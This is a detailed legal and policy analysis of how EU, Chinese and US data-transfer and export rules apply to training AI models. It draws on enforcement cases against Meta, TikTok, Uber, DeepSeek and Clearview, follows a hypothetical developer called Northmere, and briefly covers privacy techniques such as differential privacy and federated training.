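In differentially private training, the developer limits each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise. The smaller the privacy parameters ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn from the finished model about whether a particular record was in the training data. This is close to the comparison in the EDPB's third criterion, but it relies on a guarantee instead of an experiment.

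The noise makes the model worse. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way from scratch in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its guarantee had an ε of 2, so one passage of 1,024 tokens could make a given outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny δ. The guarantee covers single passages, so it protects someone with hundreds of posts much less. A frontier developer is unlikely to accept that loss of quality in pre-training, but might when fine-tuning on a small dataset from a hospital or a bank.

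### Leaving the data where they are

Iacob and colleagues propose federated training, which extends the idea of moving the model by sending it to several places at once. Northmere Inc. would send the current weights to the forum company, a Spanish publisher and other owners of data. Each would train the model on its own records for a while and send back only an update, the change in the weights. Northmere would average the updates, send out the improved model and repeat the process.

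The main obstacle is communication. For a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, one uncompressed update from one site is 140 gigabytes, too much to send over ordinary connections after every batch. Researchers have reduced the traffic by synchronising less often. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023), each site trains for hundreds of batches between exchanges. Prime Intellect used a similar method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. The machines spent 83% of their time on useful computing, compared with 96% when all of them were in the United States.

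Those projects dealt with scattered computers rather than with data that is not allowed to move. Each site in a federated run also needs enough specialised chips for its share of the work, and a company that runs a bicycle forum does not have them. If the data differ strongly between sites, the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging them produces a worse model. Northmere would also have to give every participant its unreleased weights, which may be its most valuable secret.

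Model updates can also leak training data. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that someone who sees how a small batch changes a model can reconstruct the images or text in that batch. *DAGER* (Petrov et al., 2024) improved the method for language models. The direction in which training changes each layer's weights depends on the tokens in the batch, so an attacker can test candidate tokens one by one and keep those that fit. This method recovered whole batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly.

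The attack requires the model and the update, and the coordinator of a federated run has both. If the forum company sent Northmere Inc. an update after every batch, Northmere could reasonably identify people from it. The update would then be personal data, and sending it to California would be a transfer, even though no post had left Germany in readable form.

Participants can make this much harder. If they train for longer between exchanges, each update mixes thousands of texts. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic method, Northmere would see only the sum of all the updates, and adding noise, as in differential privacy, would limit what the sum reveals. An exporter that combined these measures and tested them would have a reasonable case that its updates are anonymous, though the run would be slower and the model weaker. The finished weights would still reach California, so Northmere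 would have to show that they contain no personal data either.

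## What regulators have done about unlawful transfers

European regulators have imposed three very large fines for unlawful data transfers, on Meta in 2023, Uber in 2024 and TikTok in 2025. None of these cases concerned training data, but each resembles one of Northmere's data flows. A regulator acting against the transfer of a training corpus would use the same powers and face the same kinds of appeals.

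### Meta and the data already in America

After the CJEU struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020, Meta kept sending Facebook users' data to the United States under standard contractual clauses. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead regulator for the many technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin, opened an inquiry that August, and an Irish court then halted it for some months. By the time the DPC decided the case in May 2023, Meta had adopted the 2021 version of the clauses and added supplementary measures. In its *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US*, the DPC found that these did not address the risks the CJEU had identified.

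The DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend future transfers. It also ordered Meta to cease "the unlawful processing, including storage, in the US" of European users' data, according to JURIST's *Ireland issue €1.2B fine against Meta Ireland* (2023). The DPC's draft decision included neither the fine nor the storage order. Regulators in other member states objected, and the EDPB settled the dispute with a binding decision that required the DPC to add both.

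The storage order is the nearest European precedent for dealing with a corpus that has already left Europe, but it had little practical effect. Meta had months to comply, and in July 2023, before the deadlines passed, the Commission adopted the Data Privacy Framework. Meta joined, so it could keep sending data and argue that keeping the older data had become lawful too.

Meta is still contesting the decision. In one case, which the law firm DAC Beachcroft lists as T-325/23, it is asking the EU's General Court to annul the EDPB's binding decision. For years it was unclear whether a company could bring such a case. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) ruled in a parallel dispute over WhatsApp that it could, because the EDPB's decision binds the national regulators and is the EDPB's final position. The ruling cleared the way for Meta's appeal (Newman, 2026, *Meta’s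 appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court ruling*). A company can now challenge the same fine by suing both the EDPB in Luxembourg and its own regulator at home.

### Uber's two years without a transfer tool

In August 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million over European drivers' data that it kept on servers in the United States. The data included taxi licences, location data, photographs and identity documents, and in some cases criminal and medical records. Uber had stopped using the standard clauses in August 2021, when the Commission's position was that they did not suit importers already subject to the GDPR. It did not join the Data Privacy Framework until late 2023. More than 170 French drivers had complained through a human rights group, and the French regulator passed the case to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters.

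Uber argued that no transfer had taken place, because the drivers' phones sent the data straight to its American parent. The regulator disagreed and treated the Dutch company the drivers dealt with as the exporter, because that company and the parent together decided how the app used the drivers' data.

After the Uber decision, Northmere Inc. can avoid a transfer in flow (c) by running the European chatbot itself, but only if Northmere Ireland has no part in it. If the subsidiary signs the users' contracts or helps decide what happens to their conversations, a regulator can call it an exporter even if no conversation passes through Dublin.

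Uber called the decision flawed and said it would contest it. Because Uber had joined the framework by the time the regulator acted, the regulator had no continuing breach to stop.

### TikTok and access from China

The TikTok case is closest to flow (e), the labelling contractor's login. TikTok stored European users' data in the United States and Singapore, and staff of group companies in China accessed it remotely, according to The Echo's *TikTok given permission to challenge €530m fine*. The DPC began its inquiry in September 2021 and decided the case on 30 April 2025. It fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to tell users about them. It also ordered TikTok to suspend transfers to China unless it brought its processing into line within six months.

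TikTok had signed standard clauses with the Chinese companies. The DPC objected to TikTok's assessment of Chinese law, and in June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the DPC on that point. The court held that an exporter must be able to demonstrate that the data are safe, rejecting TikTok's argument that the exporter only needs to satisfy itself of this. It also held that a regulator may examine whether the assessment "in fact demonstrates what it purports to demonstrate". According to *The TikTok decision* (2026), by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the regulator does not have to study the foreign law itself, because a gap in the exporter's assessment is enough.

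For the German forum company in flow (b), this means that a thin assessment would be a breach even if no government ever asked for the archive. TikTok's reply that it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities did not change the outcome. The court also held that an exporter must name the destination country in its privacy notice, so a developer that sends conversations to raters in Kenya must tell users that the conversations go there.

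TikTok did better on the sanctions. The court found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's newer privacy measures, such as replacing users' names with codes, made no difference to the remedy. It set aside the corrective orders and sent them back to the DPC. According to Halpin's *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, the DPC's chair, Des Hogan, said that any new sanction would start the process afresh and that TikTok could appeal again.

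The transfers continued, and in November 2025 the High Court suspended the order until it had decided the appeal. The judge called TikTok's evidence of loss "robust" and the possible harm to fundamental rights "far from certain", according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. The DPC appealed, but the Supreme Court kept the suspension in place in April 2026, as RTÉ reported. The court is dealing with the fine separately, and in July 2026 it referred four questions to the CJEU about how regulators calculate GDPR fines, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*. By then, fifteen months after the decision, TikTok had not had to pay the fine or stop the transfers.

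(A second inquiry is running alongside. In April 2025 TikTok told the DPC that it had stored some European data in China after all, contrary to its earlier evidence, and the DPC opened a new case that July.)

The judge's balancing of harms would be harder to defend for training data. He weighed a heavy loss to the company against a risk he thought limited and brief. If TikTok eventually loses, it can shut off the access and the risk ends. A developer that kept receiving conversations for the same period could finish training a model on them, and losing the appeal would not remove them from the model.

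### DeepSeek and direct collection

The DeepSeek case is the only one about what people type into an AI system. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, has no establishment in the EU and stores its users' data in China.

Italy's regulator acted first, asking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it used the data for training. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The order was based on the GDPR as a whole, including the duty to inform users, so it was only partly about transfers.

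South Korea's regulator reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' information to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said that it used the company to improve security and the app's design, and it stopped sending the prompts that month. The regulator recommended that DeepSeek arrange for the prompts already sent to be destroyed. It treated the transfer to Volcano Engine as a disclosure separate from DeepSeek's own collection of the prompts.

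Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, took the clearest position on transfers. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to either withdraw its app from German app stores, stop the unlawful transfers, or meet the legal conditions for them. DeepSeek did not comply, and in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. She found that DeepSeek had not convincingly shown that German users' data are as well protected in China as in the EU.

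This seems to contradict the regulators' view that collecting data directly from users is not a transfer. Kamp avoided the problem by relying on DeepSeek's passing of user data to processors in China, rather than on its collection of data from users. She held that the GDPR covers DeepSeek because it offers its service to people in Germany, with an app in German. Under the EDPB's three-part test, DeepSeek is the exporter and its processors are the importers, like the foreign dress shop and the processor that handles its orders.

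The argument would fail if DeepSeek ran all its own servers and only its employees had access, but few developers operate that way. Northmere Inc. could meet the Berlin objection by choosing an American cloud provider that had joined the Data Privacy Framework. DeepSeek has no such option because China has no adequacy decision.

A report under the Digital Services Act is also weak. Apple and Google have to consider it, but they may conclude that the app is lawful. It appealed to Berlin's regulator because both companies do business in Europe, while DeepSeek has no office there on which to serve an order.

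### Penalties in China

Chinese authorities have also punished unlawful exports, though they have publicized the penalty amounts less. On 16 January 2026, the Shanghai office of the CAC published eight model cases, two of them about exports of personal information.

In one Shanghai case, a hotel company applied for a security assessment for its booking business, and the CAC replied that it had not shown a sufficient need for the export. The company went ahead anyway, and the authorities ordered it to correct the violation and fined it an undisclosed amount. In the other, a property company's app sent guests' accommodation records abroad, including financial account details, without using any of the export routes. It received an order and a warning but no fine, according to Conventus Law. The maximum fine for serious breaches of the Personal Information Protection Law is 50 million yuan or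 5% of the previous year's revenue, according to Mondaq.

The company that applied for clearance was fined while the one that ignored the system got a warning, evidently because the CAC took defying its answer more seriously than failing to ask. This matters for flow (d), where the difficult question is whether Northmere needs so many speakers. If the CAC told the Beijing company that 30,000 voices were too many, the company could not treat the reply as advice and send them anyway. Neither case involved AI training, and the authorities did not mention any order to delete data already sent abroad.

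### Orders to delete data and models

A fine leaves a trained model unchanged, so a regulator that wants to undo the benefit of an unlawful export needs a different remedy. The GDPR lets regulators order a company to erase data. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB accepted that a regulator may order a developer to erase a whole dataset, or the model itself, if the developer cannot remove the unlawfully processed part of the dataset and the order is proportionate.

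There is no public record of a European regulator doing that to a frontier model. The DPC came closest to intervening in training in August 2024, when it asked the High Court to stop X from using public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X undertook to suspend its use of the data and later made the undertaking permanent, according to William Fry's *Firm but fair DPC publishes 2024 annual report*. The undertaking covered specified data, and X did not have to withdraw a model. The dispute was about whether the training was lawful, and it led to no finding about transfers.

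In the United States, the FTC has ordered companies to delete models several times, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. It treats a model that a company built on wrongly obtained data as part of the proceeds:

- In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had to delete face-recognition models trained on its users' pictures, after misleading them about when it used face recognition.
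- In 2022 the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.
- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images from its shop cameras, along with any models derived from them, after its face-recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

None of these orders punished a transfer. In an earlier case, in 2019, the FTC found that Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy, had deceived Facebook users to harvest their data and had falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a data-transfer scheme. For the harvesting, the FTC ordered it to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them. For the false claim, the FTC ordered it to keep protecting the data it had received under Privacy Shield, or to return or delete them, but not to delete any algorithms.

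In January 2025 South Korea's data protection regulator found that Kakao Pay, a payment company, had sent Alipay, a Chinese payment group, data on about 40 million users without their consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored how likely customers were to have too little money in their accounts. The regulator fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won (some €4 million) and ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

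That order is a precedent for the view that export rules can apply to a model trained on exported data, but its usefulness for frontier models is limited because it concerned a different kind of model. The scoring model served one purpose and came almost entirely from the exported data, so destroying it removed little beyond what the breach had produced. If one archive of forum posts in a corpus of trillions of words was exported unlawfully, destroying the whole model would be very hard to call proportionate. The Korean reasoning fits much better for a voice model that Northmere fine-tuned on unlawfully exported recordings, because only the fine-tuned version would have to be destroyed.

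If a developer broke its Data Privacy Framework promises by training on data for an incompatible purpose, the FTC could in theory go further than it did in 2019, because similar deception led to several of the deletion orders.

### Collecting from companies abroad

European regulators have struggled to enforce their decisions against Clearview AI, an American company with nothing in Europe for them to seize. Clearview scraped billions of photographs of faces from the web and sold police forces a tool for searching them. Italy, Greece and France fined it €20 million each in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. All four also ordered it to stop or to delete their residents' data. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied. Clearview says that the GDPR does not apply to it. The privacy group noyb, which says Clearview has ignored the European decisions,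 filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025, hoping to hold the company's managers personally liable.

Regulators imposed the fines for scraping and using the pictures without a legal basis, and none needed to find that a transfer had taken place. So the GDPR can legally apply to a crawl run from abroad, as flow (a) would require, and still achieve nothing. Even establishing jurisdiction can take years. The British regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, and a tribunal set the fine aside in 2023. A higher tribunal ruled only in October 2025 that British data protection law did cover the company.

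Most frontier developers are easier for regulators to reach, because they want European customers and have subsidiaries, staff and bank accounts in the EU. Collecting fines is still slow. The DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, of which companies had paid barely €20 million by September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Irish law requires a court to confirm a fine before it becomes payable, and Business Recorder reported in February that companies had challenged all but two of the DPC's completed investigations. Unlike Clearview, which can lose everywhere in Europe without paying, Meta and TikTok will have to pay if they lose.

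### What supervisors obtain by asking

Irish and British regulators have changed what AI developers do mostly by talking to them. Since 2021, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has run what it calls a quasi-regulatory sandbox, in which companies voluntarily show it products before launch and it tells them what to change (*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, 2026). This work covered about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and generative AI now accounts for 79% of the DPC's engagement on AI, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

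In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). When Meta went ahead in 2025, the DPC reported that the company had improved its notices to users, made the objection form easier to use and given people longer to object. Although Meta was still able to train, users got a real chance to keep their posts out of a model beforehand, which no fine in the transfer cases gave anyone.

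Britain's ICO reported in January 2026 that Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta had changed generative AI products after it intervened (ICO, *We’re influencing change to AI products and services*, 2026). In October it announced that ten developers had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. They committed to explaining more clearly how they train on personal information and to making people's rights easier to use (Heaton, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, 2026). One of them, DeepSeek, had told the Italian regulator less than two years earlier that European law did not apply to it.

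The ICO says it will check whether the companies keep their promises. It also concedes that nobody has settled how people can get their personal data removed from a model already trained on it.

Little of this concerns transfers. Jameson's *Mind the gap* sets out the ICO's October expectations for developers, which cover transparency, lawful basis, people's rights, whether models contain personal data, and sensitive data. The DPC's observations on AI cover similar topics, plus children and automated decisions. This is probably because the supervisors are asking whether the training should happen at all, and a developer that cannot answer that never reaches the question of where the data may go. Engagement is also limited because companies choose to take part, and outsiders see only the regulator's summary of what they agreed to.

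### Proceedings and release cycles

| Case | Opened | Outcome | Time to the decision or undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's transfers | August 2020 | Fine and orders, May 2023; EU court case pending | 33 months |
| TikTok's transfers | September 2021 | Fine and orders, April 2025; orders set aside, June 2026 | 43 months |
| Grok's training data | August 2024 | X undertook to suspend use of the data | Days |
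| DeepSeek in Italy | January 2025 | Order to stop processing | Two days |

The DPC opened the TikTok inquiry fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the DPC decided the case on 30 April 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT that day, so the model's entire time there fell within the inquiry. Leading developers now replace their best models every few months.

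An inquiry that took that long into the data behind a particular model would therefore end after the developer had withdrawn the model, and any appeal would last through several more generations of models. The order would still be useful because developers reuse their training corpora and keep receiving new conversations. A developer could also have trained newer models on the old model's output, and no regulator has yet tried to trace data that far.

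In the two quick cases, the regulators acted while the company was still collecting or using the data, without first establishing every breach. But urgent measures are provisional, and a court may suspend an order to stop transfers if the company can prove a large loss, as in the TikTok litigation. A frontier developer that had planned a training run around a dataset could probably prove such a loss.

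## Transfer rules for data that is not personal

The GDPR's export chapter covers only personal data, so every fine in the transfer cases concerned information about people. A training corpus also contains source code, weather measurements, machine logs and encyclopaedia articles about geology. A German manufacturer could sell Northmere Inc. ten years of sensor readings from its milling machines under an ordinary sales contract. It would need no transfer tool, and it would not have to notify a regulator unless the readings fell under export controls on military or dual-use technology.

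Lawmakers have also written transfer rules for some data that is not personal. The EU has created versions of adequacy decisions and standard contractual clauses for confidential records that public bodies hold. The United States blocks certain sales of data about Americans because of who the buyer is, even if the seller has anonymised the data.

### Confidential records in public hands

The Data Governance Act, an EU regulation that has applied since September 2023, covers records that public bodies cannot simply publish because they contain trade secrets, confidential statistics, other people's copyright material or personal data. A national road agency, for example, might have load measurements from several thousand bridges, some of them supplied by an engineering firm that treats its methods as a trade secret. If Northmere Inc. wanted the measurements to fine-tune a model for engineers,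 Article 5 of the Act, in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, would take it through three steps:

1. When it applies, Northmere tells the agency that it intends to take the data outside the EU, and why.
2. If the agency cannot protect the firm's secrets by altering the data or supervising access, it needs the firm's permission. Northmere then has to tell the firm about the transfer and the safeguards, and the agency must refuse if the firm does not agree.
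3. Northmere commits itself by contract to respect confidentiality and intellectual property after the data have left, and accepts the courts of the agency's member state.

The Commission can simplify the last step by adopting model clauses for the contract. It can also declare that a country's protection of trade secrets and intellectual property is essentially equivalent to the EU's, works in practice and comes with effective access to courts. Northmere would then not need to make the commitments. In a note on the negotiations, the Council of the EU (2021) called these findings "adequacy decisions" and described their procedure as equivalent to the GDPR's. The Commission would examine much the same things as it does for personal data.

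The European Commission appears to have used neither power. The terms in its *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* serve a different law, the Data Act, and deal with sharing data and switching cloud providers. BCLP's *EU Data Act* warns that these terms do not replace the GDPR's transfer clauses, so a file that mixes machine logs with the names of machine operators may need two different sets of "standard contractual clauses".

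One reason for the disuse is probably that few developers request data. The Commission may approve a country only if there are a substantial number of requests across the EU. The Act also excludes data held by public broadcasters, libraries, museums, schools and state-owned companies, which hold much of the text language-model developers would want, and it does not oblige any agency to release protected data.

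The Act also lets agencies go further than a contract by requiring Northmere to work inside a secure processing environment, where the agency supervises every operation on the data. The agency may check the results and forbid Northmere to use any that endanger other people's rights. The road agency could therefore let Northmere fine-tune its model there and refuse to release the weights if they revealed the engineering firm's methods. The GDPR's standard clauses give an exporter no comparable control. The practical difficulty is that the road agency would need staff who can test a model for memorised secrets.

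The Digital Omnibus would repeal the Data Governance Act and move its rules on protected public data into the Data Act. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, the merger should not change the meaning of existing terms unless the text clearly provides for it. The draft would also let public bodies charge very large companies more and set special conditions on the data those companies receive, including limits on what it can be used for. A frontier developer could therefore face stricter terms because of its economic power, wherever it is based.

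### Health records

The Data Governance Act allows later EU laws to classify certain non-personal public data as highly sensitive. The Commission must then set special conditions for exporting them, which may include technical arrangements, limits on who receives the data and, in exceptional cases, a restriction on the transfer itself.

The European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 makes use of this. It will let companies and researchers apply for permits to use patient records for purposes that include training and testing algorithms. Most of this use begins in March 2029, and genomic data follow by March 2031, according to the European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025). Permit holders will work in a secure environment and may download only non-personal data from it.

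Even the non-personal data count as highly sensitive if sending them abroad creates a risk that someone could re-identify patients by means beyond those "reasonably likely" to be used. The GDPR's test stops at means that are reasonably likely. Records of a rare disease with forty patients across Europe are an obvious example. EU law therefore already allows export conditions on some data that are anonymous under the GDPR. The Commission appears not to have set those conditions yet, and has little reason to do so before 2029. Once the Omnibus repeals the Data Governance Act, the power to set them would have to move to the Data Act as well.

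The rule on downloads matters more for a developer. If Northmere trained a diagnostic model inside the environment, it could download the weights only if they contained no personal data. Hamburg's regulator and the EDPB disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data, but here a public body would have to decide before the weights left, instead of a regulator investigating years afterwards.

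### Orders from foreign governments

Article 32 of the Data Act, whose text EUR-Lex also carries, has applied since September 2025 and deals with a narrower danger. It obliges cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where that would conflict with EU or national law. If the German manufacturer stored its sensor readings with the Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company, and an American agency demanded them, the provider would have to work through the following:

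- It may comply if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance.
- Without an agreement, and where compliance risks a conflict with EU or national law, it may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and to give reasons and show proportionality, and if a court there can review the provider's objection and weigh the interests that EU law protects.
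- It can ask a national authority in the EU for an opinion on whether these conditions are met, for example when trade secrets are at stake.
- If it does comply, it hands over the minimum and normally tells the customer first.

The Commission cannot approve countries or adopt binding clauses here. It can only issue guidelines on applying the conditions, so a provider has to judge each order separately. An American provider may also be unable to comply with both EU and US law, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires it to hand over data it controls wherever the data is stored.

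Article 32 does not regulate training. The manufacturer may still sell the readings to Northmere Inc., which is a buyer and not a cloud provider, and once the files are in California they are no longer held in the EU.

The Omnibus would address commercial recipients in one situation. The Data Act requires makers of connected products to share the data the products generate with users and with third parties the users choose. For instance, a farmer could ask a tractor maker to send the tractor's data to Northmere Ireland. At present, the maker may refuse to protect trade secrets only in exceptional circumstances and if serious economic damage is highly likely. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the Omnibus would lower this threshold and also let the maker refuse if there is a high risk that the secrets will reach entities in countries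 that protect them poorly.

In the Council's May draft, the new ground for refusing to share data extends to European subsidiaries under foreign control. The maker may cite weak laws, arbitrary enforcement or undue political influence, and does not have to analyse the whole foreign legal system. It cannot refuse every company from a country, it must notify the authorities, and the user can challenge the decision. This resembles a transfer impact assessment, except that a maker that finds a serious risk may still share the data. If the tractor maker refused Northmere Ireland because of its American parent, it would have trouble defending the decision, since American courts enforce trade secrets vigorously. MediaLaws' *The Data Omnibus* describes the Omnibus's category of protected non-personal data, together with Article 32, as a protection scheme similar to the GDPR.

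### The plan for EU data abroad

In its Data Union Strategy of November 2025, the Commission set out to treat international flows of non-personal data as a matter of economic security. It promised to issue, by the end of June 2026, guidelines for judging how other countries treat EU companies and their data, and to introduce, by the end of September, measures to protect sensitive non-personal data. It also promised a "toolbox" against data leakage and unjustified localisation (rules that force companies to keep data in a country). The strategy's text dates the toolbox to the first quarter of 2026, but its list of actions dates it to the second quarter.

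The toolbox could draw on the EU's trade enforcement law and on the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets the EU retaliate against economic pressure. Under the toolbox, the Commission would also consider whether a country treats European companies fairly, which is not part of an adequacy decision. A country with excellent trade-secret law could therefore pass the adequacy test but fail the toolbox's test because it treats European companies unfairly.

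Progress has been slow. On 8 July 2026, after the deadlines for the guidelines and the toolbox had passed, the Commission opened a consultation. Matheson's *EU Commission launches targeted consultation on safeguarding EU's data sovereignty* (2026) lists its questions, including whether foreign authorities had demanded sensitive non-personal data as a condition of market access. The Commission later extended the September deadline for replies, according to MLex's *Evidence of foreign barriers to data sovereignty sought by EU* (2026). In *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, Pliauškaitė observed that attention was moving from personal to non-personal data but that the consultation did not seem to feed into any specific initiative. The European Commission's *Data Union* page, updated on 5 November, still listed the guidelines and the toolbox as planned actions and the model contract terms as published.

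### The American rule on bulk data

The US Justice Department's final rule on sensitive data, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), took effect on 8 April 2025. It carries out a 2024 executive order, and the department says it is needed because certain governments could threaten national security if they obtained bulk data on Americans. The rule names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons", such as companies based in these countries, companies elsewhere that are at least 50% owned by such countries or companies, and people who work for either kind of company or live mainly in a country of concern.

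The rule applies once the data in a company's dealings with the same foreign party over twelve months exceed a threshold:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 US persons |
| Other biological profiles, such as protein data | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers, such as faces and voiceprints | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 US devices |
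| Health data | More than 10,000 US persons |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 US persons |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | More than 100,000 US persons |

If a dataset mixes categories, the lowest relevant threshold applies. Certain data about government employees and sensitive government sites have no threshold.

These numbers refer to the people whom the data describe, identifiable or not. The rule covers anonymised, pseudonymised, de-identified and encrypted data, because the Department expects hostile governments to combine datasets and work out the identities. A hospital's anonymised scans might therefore be outside the GDPR while the same kind of file about Americans is subject to an export ban.

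Under the definition that CustomsMobile reproduces, the rule covers data brokerage and vendor, employment and investment agreements that give a country of concern or a covered person access to the data. Data brokerage, which includes selling data and licensing access to them, is prohibited. Any of the other agreements is also prohibited if it gives access to bulk genomic and similar biological data. Otherwise, these agreements are restricted, so a company may enter into them if it follows security requirements set by the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

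Northmere Inc. might buy de-identified chest X-rays of 20,000 Americans to fine-tune a medical model. It could not resell them to a company in Chengdu under any contract. It could hire that company to label them if it met the security requirements, which aim to keep covered persons from seeing data they could link to an individual. The rule therefore still applies to de-identified X-rays, but de-identification can help make the labelling lawful. If Northmere used the Kenyan contractor instead, the rule would normally not apply unless the contractor was itself a covered person.

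The rule does not cover much of a web corpus, because it excludes data already lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media. It also excludes information that does not relate to individuals, including trade secrets, source code and bridge measurements. Publications such as books and films are exempt too, because the emergency-powers statute behind the rule does not let the president block trade in them.

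### A chatbot as a data broker

The rule's first example of prohibited brokerage involves an AI model. CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions* describes a company headquartered in a country of concern whose American subsidiary trains a chatbot in the United States on bulk sensitive data about Americans. The chatbot can reproduce those data in its replies, although disclosing them is not its main use. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. According to the reasoning quoted by the law firm Jackson Lewis, the subsidiary knows or should know that a subscriber could prompt the chatbot for the training data, so it is licensing access to the data, which is brokerage.

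The ban binds every US person, not only subsidiaries with Chinese or Russian owners, so Northmere Inc. would be in the same position if its model could disclose health data on more than 10,000 Americans and it sold a subscription to a covered person. Northmere could hardly claim not to know that its model might disclose such data, because researchers have published experiments that extracted training data from commercial chatbots. It would have to keep such records out of training, show by testing that nobody can extract them in bulk, or refuse to sell to covered persons. Blocking users in China would not exclude every covered person, because a company in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner is also covered.

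Under the EDPB's criteria, the comparable question is whether each reply containing personal data is a transfer. The American rule avoids counting replies because it applies when access is sold, before anyone has extracted anything. It also avoids the dispute over whether weights "contain" data, since it depends on whether a customer can get the data out.

The example does not specify how much data a model must be able to disclose, and reciting one patient's record is far from reciting 10,000. It also does not mention published weights. The rule defines brokerage as selling data, licensing access to data or making similar commercial transactions, and a developer could argue that a free download is none of these. If that argument succeeded, a laboratory in Beijing could download a model that it could not lawfully subscribe to, and could then probe it without any filters.

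The Department phased in the rule. Until 8 July 2025 it did not prioritise civil enforcement against companies that were trying in good faith to comply. Since October 2025, companies with restricted transactions have also had to run compliance programmes and commission annual audits. The maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The prohibition and its chatbot example were unchanged in CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, last checked for updates in February 2026.

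### How far adequacy and contracts can stretch

| Rule | What it protects | What triggers it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Governance Act | Trade secrets, copyright, confidential statistics | Protected public data going to a country without an equivalence finding | The public body |
| Health Data Space Regulation | Patients' anonymity | Non-personal health data leaving the EU with a risk of re-identification | The Commission, by setting conditions |
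| Data Act, Article 32 | Interests protected by EU or national law, including trade secrets and national security | A foreign authority's order to a cloud provider | The provider |
| Omnibus ground for refusal (proposed) | Manufacturers' trade secrets | A recipient subject to weak foreign protection | The manufacturer, subject to challenge |
| US bulk data rule | National security | A recipient tied to a listed country, plus the type and volume of data | The US company, under fixed lists and thresholds |

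An adequacy decision needs a standard that a foreign country could meet. Trade secrets have one, because members of the World Trade Organization already owe each other a minimum level of protection. The Commission could compare Japan's trade-secret law with the EU's without much controversy, although it would still have to examine what the Japanese state can access. National security offers no such standard. The Justice Department does not ask how well Chinese law protects data, and no reform of that law would answer its objection, which is to the Chinese state having the data at all. (China's own category of important data also protects security, but depends on the data and not on the destination.)

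Contracts carry over better to data that is not personal. The engineering firm knows that the road agency's file contains its measurements, can afford lawyers and may recognise its own methods in a rival's product. The woman who wrote about bicycle gears has none of these advantages, so promises about trade secrets are more likely to lead to a lawsuit than promises about forum posts. Proof would still be hard, since a model that gives good advice about bridges may have learned it from textbooks. The American rule also relies on contracts, but its onward-transfer clause serves the government instead of the people in the data. A US company that sells bulk data to a buyer in a foreign country that is not a country of concern must make the buyer promise not to pass the data on to a country of concern or a covered person. The company must also report suspected breaches to the Department.

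Volume thresholds work poorly for data that is not personal. Counting people makes sense for X-rays, but source code describes nobody. Size is a poor measure too, because a single page with a chemical formula may be worth more than a terabyte of machine logs. A rule for technical data would have to classify the content, and classifying billions of documents is much harder than looking up who owns the buyer.

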